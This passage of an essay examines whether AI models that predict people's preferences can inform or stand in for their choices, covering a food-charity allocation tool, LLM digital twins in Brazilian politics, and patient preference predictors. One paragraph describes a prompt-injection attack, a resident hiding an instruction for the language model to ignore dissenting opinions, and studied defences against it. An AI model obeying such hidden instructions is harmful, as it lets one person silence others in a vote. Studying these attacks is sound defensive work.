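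So the weights don't produce more transplants, and whatever young patients who drink little gain, other patients lose. Freedman and colleagues advise against using the weights in a real exchange because the workers may not represent the public, they had no medical advice on matters such as the outlook for someone who has had skin cancer, and the study used only two ages, which is too few. The researchers consider the method technically ready, but it still lacks a proper way to decide whose judgements to collect. Patients, donors and surgeons would all have a claim to be asked.

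### People who could inspect their own models

The food-donation system went further in involving the people affected. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers choose the recipients by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

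For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year building an algorithm that matches food donations to recipient organisations. They worked with 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The main conflict was between need and distance. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the poorest neighbourhoods means longer drives for the volunteers.

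Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, number of clients, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, and how much they had received lately. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100. The software learned a weighted sum for each person from these answers, as in the self-driving-car system. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, giving points for each feature.

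Fifteen people finished this stage. They saw graphs of both models without being told which was which, along with every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answers, and picked the model that better represented them. Ten picked the learned model and five picked the rule they had written. For the 14 people with results, the learned models were right on average 83% of the time on 50 new comparisons per person, and the written rules 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%, and for one participant the written rule was right 80% of the time and the learned model 56%.

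Not every participant chose the more accurate model. The director of a shelter chose his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%. He didn't trust his answers to individual cases, and thought that policy should come from principles. This is a meta-preference about how to work out his preferences, and a system that kept the more accurate model would have overridden it. Other participants used both methods, writing rules and answering questions, to correct themselves. One volunteer found that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When she wrote a rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter, and then answered new questions to retrain her model.

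For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The researchers chose the Borda count partly because it tolerates errors in the predictions. All but one of the participants who discussed the matter thought that different groups should have different amounts of influence. The researchers averaged the weights they proposed and divided each group's votes equally among its members. *WeBuildAI* gives the staff's 46 votes out of 100 to three employees. If only the 15 people who finished have a vote, the shares are:

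| Group | Votes out of 100 | People who finished | Votes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46 | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Donors | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |

Participants gave the staff the most votes because the staff run the whole operation. They gave donors the fewest because donors have no part in it once the food leaves the building, and the donors agreed. Yet each donor ended up with more votes than each recipient, because fewer donors stayed to the end of the study to share their group's votes. A designer who sets weights by group has to watch for this, or recruit people in proportion to the weights.

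Lee and colleagues did not give a vote to the people who eat the food, because most don't know how it reaches them and the charity has no contact details for them. The researchers relied on the recipient organisations to represent these people. The participants were also volunteers, and nearly all of them were white.

When the researchers ran the algorithm on records of past donations, it gave more to recipients in greater need than the dispatchers had, without increasing the distance the food travelled. This is encouraging, but the dispatchers often went by convenience, so any formula that took poverty into account might have done better than they did. We therefore can't tell from this test how much of the gain came from learning and combining 15 or more people's preferences. The participants' reactions are better evidence for the voting. They considered the resulting algorithm fair and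 trusted it, and several became more sympathetic to the charity's difficulties.

The researchers built the tool into the charity's existing contact-management software. In about five seconds, it lists the top twelve organisations for a donation, with each one's Borda score, average rank in each group, and distinguishing features. A dispatcher then picks one. The tool's effect on who gets food would therefore also depend on the dispatcher, since someone in a hurry could still choose the nearest of the twelve.

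### Policies and party lines in Brazil

The augmented-democracy system deals with whole government programmes. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used data from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers compared pairs of proposals, such as investing in clean energy or expanding a scheme for subsidised medicines, from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals, or about 33 choices per person. Gudiño-Rosero reprints the study in his 2026 thesis with the same results.

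The researchers fine-tuned each of six language models on the choices of half the participants. They described each participant by age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices from these descriptions alone. The best, Meta's LLaMA-2, was right 77% of the time, and three others, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, were right about 70% of the time. A much smaller and older language model did no better than chance.

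These are digital twins only in a loose sense. The model had no data on the choices of the people it was predicting, so two left-leaning graduates of the same age and sex in the same city would have the same digital twin.

The researchers' baseline was what they call a bundle rule, which assumes that left-leaning people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The six language models predicted choices more accurately than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons across four situations. When left-leaning participants picked one of Lula's proposals over one that wasn't in his programme, the bundle rule predicted the choice 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models also predicted 65–77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, for which the bundle rule makes no prediction.

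So the models had learned more than party lines, but they may not have learned much about individuals. Some proposals are popular with nearly everyone, and a model that had learned only which ones would still beat the bundle rule and do well on choices within one programme. The mega-study of digital twins showed how much accuracy can come from such general patterns. A tougher baseline would predict, for every pair, the proposal that more participants in the training half preferred.

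The language models helped more with the group as a whole. For each proposal, the researchers calculated a win rate, the share of comparisons it won, and measured how well a small sample's win rates matched those of all 267 people. Win rates from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30% of the variation in win rates between proposals. When a language model trained on those 13 people added predicted choices for about 50 others, the figure rose to about 75%. With a quarter of the participants, adding predicted choices raised the figure by 7 to 10 percentage points.

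Data from only 13 people is noisy, which helps explain the large gain. They make about 425 choices, so each proposal appears in about 13 comparisons and its win rate has a standard error of around 14 percentage points. The language model can reduce that noise because it learned in its original training which proposals resemble each other and which are likely to be popular. The predicted choices add no new information about the 50 people themselves. That may not matter to a council that only wants to know which projects the town likes, but it matters a great deal to a resident whose twin is supposed to vote for her.

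In another version, GPT-3.5 Turbo used some of a person's own choices to predict others, which improved the estimates for the whole group more than using demographics alone did. Training the model also worked better than giving it a summary of the favourite candidate's proposals.

Gudiño-Rosero says that language models aren't ready for use in a full system of augmented democracy. All six models predicted left-leaning and college-educated participants better than others, so the people represented worst would include many who already have less political influence. Reversing the order of the two proposals could also change a model's answer, and in some cases the answers agreed less than 70% of the time.

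The models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it is unclear whether they would represent individuals better. When Park and colleagues switched their twins to a much newer model, predictions from demographics improved as much as predictions from interviews. The Brazilian participants were also self-selected and mostly left-leaning, and the researchers make no claim about Brazilians in general.

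### When nobody has fixed the options

All four systems choose from options that somebody has supplied. *Generative Social Choice* uses a language model to write the options as well. The model predicts how well any statement would represent a person, based on what that person has written, and writes new statements to suit a particular group.

In a pilot, 100 Americans wrote about their views on abortion policy, and software produced five statements meant to represent them all. It added one statement at a time, looking for wording that a fifth of the participants would strongly agree with. If the language model wrote statements and predicted agreement perfectly, the process would guarantee that no possible statement could give every member of a group of 20 or more people a level of representation that none of them had received.

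The researchers then asked a new sample of 100 Americans to judge the five statements, with 20 people matched to each. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. Using new people made this a stricter test than asking the original writers. But the five statements describe a disagreement without settling it. A council could use the method to learn that many residents want the library open on Sundays, but it would still need a voting rule to choose between the library and the cycle lane.

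Gudiño-Rosero built language-model agents from the speeches, votes and documents of Swiss members of parliament between 2003 and 2023, and had the agents from each party deliberate on twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Their statements often covered more of the views within a party than its official communications did, though mainly for parties of the left and centre. Official statements have a different purpose, since a party in a referendum campaign usually wants to sound united.

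### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' answers about hypothetical treatments only 68% of the time.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", a statistical model that would estimate what a patient wants from the preferences of people with similar characteristics. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in which a language model would learn from the patient's own writing and records. These correspond roughly to the demographic twins and the interview twins that Park and colleagues compared.

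The relatives' 68% accuracy is easy to beat on some questions. If 75% of patients would refuse a treatment, predicting refusal for everybody would be right 75% of the time, but it would be wrong about every patient who wanted the treatment. A daughter may know that her father is one of those patients. A fair test would therefore report errors separately for patients who would want the treatment and patients who would refuse it.

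The personalised version is meant to find the exceptions, but research on digital twins gives mixed evidence that it can. Facebook posts did little to help language models predict personality, while a two-hour interview improved predictions on a general survey by about nine percentage points. A recorded conversation with a doctor about treatment would probably help more than years of emails. Researchers also have to test such models on people who can still answer, and these people may not know what they would want in a state they have never experienced.

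### Software that stands for election

A few people have tried to give software political power directly. Gudiño-Rosero lists AI candidates or representatives in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark, Romania and Japan, and says they attracted more media attention than votes. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. These projects offered a single system for everyone, whereas augmented democracy would give each citizen a separate agent, so we can infer little from their failure about how voters would treat an agent of their own.

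People appear more open to AI in government in surveys than in election results. Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries in which a quarter favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In a 2024 study, more than 60% of participants would have approved of giving an AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. People may be more willing to let software contribute to a decision, which is how the food charity uses it, than to let it decide alone.

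Real votes would give people a reason to attack the software. If a system reads residents' written opinions, a resident could hide an instruction in theirs telling the language model to ignore everyone who disagrees. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on data from a 2023 British experiment in deliberation, to see how their success depended on the rhetoric used and on how evenly opinion was divided. He also tested defences, including a detector for hidden instructions and further training of the language model. A council that only counts predicted rankings is less exposed, because residents choose between options, such as a shelter and a cycle lane, and can't add instructions to those choices.

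## Whether a prediction can stand in for a person's choice

If the council's software correctly predicts that Ruth would vote for the cycle lane, she still hasn't voted. The council can check the prediction by asking her, but the prediction's accuracy doesn't settle whether the council has the authority to count it as her vote. Similarly, a surgeon who is 99% sure that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, and a bank can't take out a mortgage in Omar's name just because it correctly predicts that he would sign.

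Medical ethicists have argued about this in detail, because doctors often treat patients who can't say what they want. Under a standard called substituted judgement, a relative decides as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that doing it is right. Better predictions help only with the factual question.

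### When statistics contradict the person

In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares predicted preferences with a puzzle from American law. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the city's blue buses and the Red Bus Company runs the rest, but a somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to Red Bus. A civil court need only find that Blue Bus was more likely than not responsible, yet most American courts would not rule against Blue Bus on the percentage alone. They want evidence about this particular bus, such as a second witness who says it belonged to Blue Bus. They may want this even if that second witness is so unreliable that the testimony should make the court less confident.

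Sharadin then imagines a patient whose written instructions refuse palliative care. The hospital gives it anyway, because its model estimates a 99.94% chance that someone with her characteristics would want it. Nobody proposes using a predictor this way, but it is hard to say what the hospital did wrong. Suppose people write down the opposite of what they want 2% of the time. Of 10,000 people like her, 9,994 want the care and about 200 of those refuse it by mistake, while only six refuse it and mean it. So a patient whose instructions refuse the care would still have about a 97% chance of wanting it. Her instructions would be more likely right than wrong only if fewer than about six people in 10,000 made such mistakes.

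She therefore can't complain that the hospital made her less likely to get the treatment she wants. Sharadin also assumes that she has no separate wish for the hospital to obey her instructions, which he would find odd if the instructions were mistaken. He offers two explanations of why the case still seems wrong:

- The hospital violates her autonomy by treating her preferences as if her age, sex and education had caused them, when she formed them for reasons.
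- The hospital does nothing wrong in relying on statistics, but relying on them sounds disrespectful. A dinner guest might bring wine because the host listens to public radio and such listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. This doesn't imply that the host can't make up her own mind, though she might take it that way until the guest explains.

Sharadin is tempted by the second explanation, but he concludes only that anyone who thinks bare statistics can't settle Jane's case should have the same worry about patients.

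The wine example is only weakly comparable to the hospital case, because the guest doesn't overrule anything the host has said. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) gives a better explanation, taken from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Written instructions are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs them is making a decision, much like someone signing a will, so she can reasonably want the hospital to follow them even if a model could guess her preferences more accurately. This explains why raising 99.94% to 99.99% wouldn't help the hospital. It also limits the objection, because a patient who left no instructions has made no decision for the hospital to override.

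### What personal data adds

Critics of the original patient preference predictor said that it used the wrong kind of data, since facts about people of the same age and sex don't reveal a patient's own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a personalised version, partly to meet this objection. This version learns from the patient's own writing and records.

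Some critics add that a machine can't appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that this objection holds software to a higher standard than relatives. If a daughter remembers her father saying last month that he would refuse a ventilator, doctors will take this seriously even if she doesn't know why he said it. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues also say that the software could point to evidence for people to judge, such as an email in which a man wrote, after his friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state.

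The philosopher Jakob Mainz raised a different objection, that people have preferences about how others work out their preferences. A patient might accept either treatment but hate the idea of a hospital inferring her wishes from her Facebook likes. This is a meta-preference, like that of the shelter director who rejected the more accurate model of himself. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor voluntary and let people choose which types of data to exclude. Some patients also want their family to decide, though the paper cites a finding that only 21.8% still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

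These replies work well against the demand for reasons and against Mainz. They don't turn a prediction into a decision, and its defenders now largely accept this. Funer and Hempeler rank the possible grounds for treating someone:

1. what the patient decides now;
2. what the patient decided earlier, in writing or in a planned conversation;
3. what the patient would presumably want, given their values and past choices;
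4. what would benefit the patient most.

A predictor belongs on the third level, however accurate it is.

The predictor's designers also have to say which preferences it should predict. Earp and colleagues want treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even where fear would have led the patient to choose otherwise. For example, they don't think a drip should be ruled out because a patient with a morbid fear of needles might have refused it. That is sensible for needles, but it makes the predictor harder to test. If patients' actual answers can misrepresent their values, somebody has to decide which refusals come from fear before measuring the predictor's error rate.

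### People who cannot choose and people nobody asked

According to Funer and Hempeler, between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make a key decision when doctors need one. Without a prediction, doctors rely on a relative's guess, which is wrong about a third of the time, or on their own view of what is best. A first prototype, built by Georg Starke and colleagues, was right up to 70.6% of the time. Even this modest accuracy might help a patient who has no relatives.

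Ruth's case is different because she can choose for herself and the council could ask her. Predicting her vote only saves her some effort and the council some money. A wrong prediction is also harder to excuse when the council could have prevented it by asking her one question.

Ruth could still authorise the software to vote for her. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) makes a proposal similar to Hidalgo's, in which citizens decide how much freedom their voting agents have and when to step in, and compares this to hiring a lawyer. The agent's authority then comes from Ruth's permission, which she can withdraw, and its accuracy is only a reason for her to give that permission. If she never answers the council's letter, she hasn't given permission, however accurate the model is.

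If the council treated the predictions like an opinion poll, it wouldn't need anyone's permission to vote on their behalf. Its authority to build a shelter comes from its own election, and the predictions would inform its decision. But it couldn't defend an unpopular shelter by saying that the residents had chosen it. It would still need a lawful and fair way to collect the data.

### Preferences or agreed standards

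Some critics think that designers shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences in the first place, even with everyone's permission. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attack four theses that they call "preferentist". The council's software needs much less than all four:

| Thesis | Main objections | What the council's software needs |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly as if maximising a utility function | People make systematic mistakes, may find options incomparable, and form preferences from values and reasons | Only that past answers help predict later ones |
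| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too | Rationality doesn't require this, and the theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable | Nothing, because it counts predicted ballots |
| An AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible | Preferences change and depend on context, so there may be no single set to satisfy | Only that Ruth's ballot should reflect what she wants from this list |
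| An AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences | Majorities can want harmful things, and people's gains may not be comparable | A limited version, covering only the projects on the list |

Armstrong's agenda doesn't depend on the first thesis, but it is more vulnerable because having a powerful AI pursue a utility function built for each person requires something close to the second and third.

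Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people affected. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, so counting their preferences would allow it, but an agreed standard could give copyright holders a veto. A personal assistant would follow the standard of a good assistant. If Ruth were torn between two careers, it would help her understand them without pretending to know which was better. It would also refuse to help her harm somebody else.

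They argue that chatbot developers already do something like this. People who rate answers for helpfulness or harmlessness judge whether the answers meet a standard, and may not be reporting what they would like for themselves. If so, part of the dispute is about how to describe existing methods.

The best defence of preference models builds on what these critics concede. They accept preferences as evidence of people's values, and they accept learned preferences in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are willing to trade one value against another. A council choosing between a shelter and a lane is close to such a setting. Residents could agree in advance on a standard for which decisions the software may inform and how to weight people's votes, and the preference model would then work within it. The food charity's participants did roughly this when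 they set each group's share of the vote.

Relying on agreed standards also raises a problem of authority when people haven't agreed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following the norms people would hypothetically agree to, but somebody has to predict those norms, and a prediction that people would agree is not their agreement. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that real negotiation burdens the communities concerned with explaining their values, and that the result may depend on whether they have the institutions to do so.

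The critique is therefore a strong objection to giving a powerful AI a fixed utility function, but a much weaker one to predicting votes on a short list of options. It still gives the council a reason to settle some matters, such as step-free access to whatever it builds, before counting any preferences.

### Living with a model of oneself

If residents know that the software learns from what they read, reading becomes partly a way of voting. Omar might avoid an article opposing the shelter because he fears that opening it will count against the shelter. His clicks would then be weaker evidence of his interests, and he would know less about the objections. A model that was accurate before residents knew about it could become less accurate afterwards.

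Other people may refuse to supply data. Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents want the shelter and 400 want the lane, but half of the shelter's supporters and a fifth of the lane's opt out. The software then has data from 300 supporters of the shelter and 320 of the lane, so the lane appears to have a majority. Estimating the missing votes from those 620 people would repeat the error unless something else in the data showed who had opted out.

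The debate about patients contains more argument than evidence on this point. Critics worry that patients will be less candid with doctors if a recording of the conversation will train a predictor. Earp and colleagues answer that doctors would record only with explicit consent, and that patients could choose another source of data. These measures protect privacy, but a patient who consents to being recorded may still speak more carefully. Earp and colleagues also cite research in which people who felt able to express their "true self" online posted more often and more revealingly on Facebook. But that research doesn't show how people would post if they expected a hospital to use the posts.

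Their stronger reply is that the existing methods have the same weakness. Someone planning future care in front of relatives may play up family or religious values and say little about wanting freedom. The council's survey also has this problem. Since both sources are distorted, comparing them requires measuring the distortion in each.

People may also defer to the model. Critics of the patient predictor fear that relatives will find it hard to argue with what looks like a direct answer. A language model can make this worse, because its prose may sound just as confident when the prediction is a guess. Earp and colleagues think disagreement could help by making relatives explain whether they are following the patient's wishes or their own. They accept that it could also add to relatives' stress and want researchers to test this.

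The largest loss may be the thinking people do when they have to decide. Patients who plan their future care with a doctor often work out what they want during the conversation. A local vote can prompt the same thinking in Ruth, who may change her mind when a neighbour describes waiting for the bus in the rain. If the software casts her vote before that conversation, it may represent her current opinion correctly but miss the one she would have reached. Writing a rule similarly led the food charity volunteer to decide that size shouldn't matter.

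In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), the security researcher Bruce Schneier imagines a similar agent that votes continually on its owner's behalf, but he warns against leaving everything to the AIs, because democracy needs human deliberation. A reader of the essay points out that whoever sets the timetable could call votes faster than people can update their preferences. A fixed notice period would prevent that. The council could also invite a random group of residents to discuss the projects before voting, then check how much their votes differ from the software's predictions.

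### When to ask

The simplest safeguard is a veto, in which the software shows Ruth her predicted vote and casts it unless she objects. This protects only people who check their predictions. Suppose the software is wrong about 170 of 1,000 residents, and 8% check, the same share as voted on Madrid's square. About 14 of the 170 would correct their votes, and the other 156 wrong votes would be cast. An appeal after the decision helps if the council can reverse the decision, as with a bus timetable, but comes too late once construction is finished.

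Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler suggested for their original patient predictor. It could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that applies unless a relative objects, or a strong default that applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. Of the three, the strong default gives the software the most power over patients who can't object.

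The software could also ask whenever it is unsure. If asking Ruth costs her *c* in time and annoyance, and a wrong vote costs her *L*, then it should ask when its confidence *p* satisfies

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*, which means *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

If a wrong vote is ten times as bad as an interruption, the software should ask whenever it is less than 90% confident. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold rises to 98%. Sharadin likewise thinks the right threshold probably depends on how serious the case is and what other ways of deciding exist. When a patient can't answer, a prediction slightly better than chance might be enough to choose between two medically equal treatments. The formula therefore gives one reason to treat Ruth and the patient differently.

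A high confidence threshold returns many decisions to people. The table below assumes that the software is well calibrated, so it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Average accuracy doesn't show how confidence varies between predictions, so the table also assumes a spread of confidence for each of two models answering yes-or-no questions. The weaker model is right 75% of the time, and its confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The better model is right 83% of the time, close to the best ordinary twins on yes-or-no survey questions, and its predictions become steadily more common as confidence rises, from none at 50% to the most at 100%.

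| Confidence required | Returned by the weaker model | Returned by the better model | Better model's accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 16% | 87% |
| 80% | 60% | 36% | 91% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% | 95% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 98% |

At a 90% threshold, the council would have to ask each resident about nearly two-thirds of decisions, even with the better model. With 20 decisions a year, that is about 13 questions each, which many people might accept. With 300 decisions, it is 192 questions, and the council would again have the low turnout it wanted to avoid. It would then have to accept more errors or leave some votes uncast.

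The council also needs to check the confidence figures. It could ask 200 randomly chosen residents whether they agree with votes that the better model would have cast for them at the 90% threshold. If the model is calibrated, about 95% should agree, with a standard error of 1.5 points, so an overconfident model that was right only 85% of the time would be easy to detect. The council should repeat the check for different groups, since a model can be well calibrated overall but overconfident about a minority.

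Reasonable models can also give different predictions for the same person. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, points out that designers must choose which facts to include and how to weigh them, and that more than one choice may be reasonable. If one defensible model gives a 92% probability that Ruth wants the lane and another gives only 65%, the council should ask her, even though the first prediction passes the threshold.

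No threshold would have protected the patient whose instructions contradicted a 99.94% prediction. Protecting her would have required a separate rule that a person's own decision always overrides the software's. The software's scope also needs limits. The council might let it vote on benches and bus shelters but never on whether to demolish somebody's home. Even a perfect prediction can't replace a person's own consent where the law requires it, as for marriage or for surgery on someone able to decide.

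Ruth could also turn a prediction into a choice by approving it. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that their predictor draft a patient's instructions, which the patient would edit while still able to. The council could similarly send Ruth a completed ballot and count it only if she signs it. This takes less effort than filling in a blank ballot, but she might sign without thinking. The council could send blank ballots to a random tenth of residents and compare the results. If the completed ballots produced noticeably more votes for the shelter, the council would know that the drafts were influencing people and could go back to sending everyone blank ballots.
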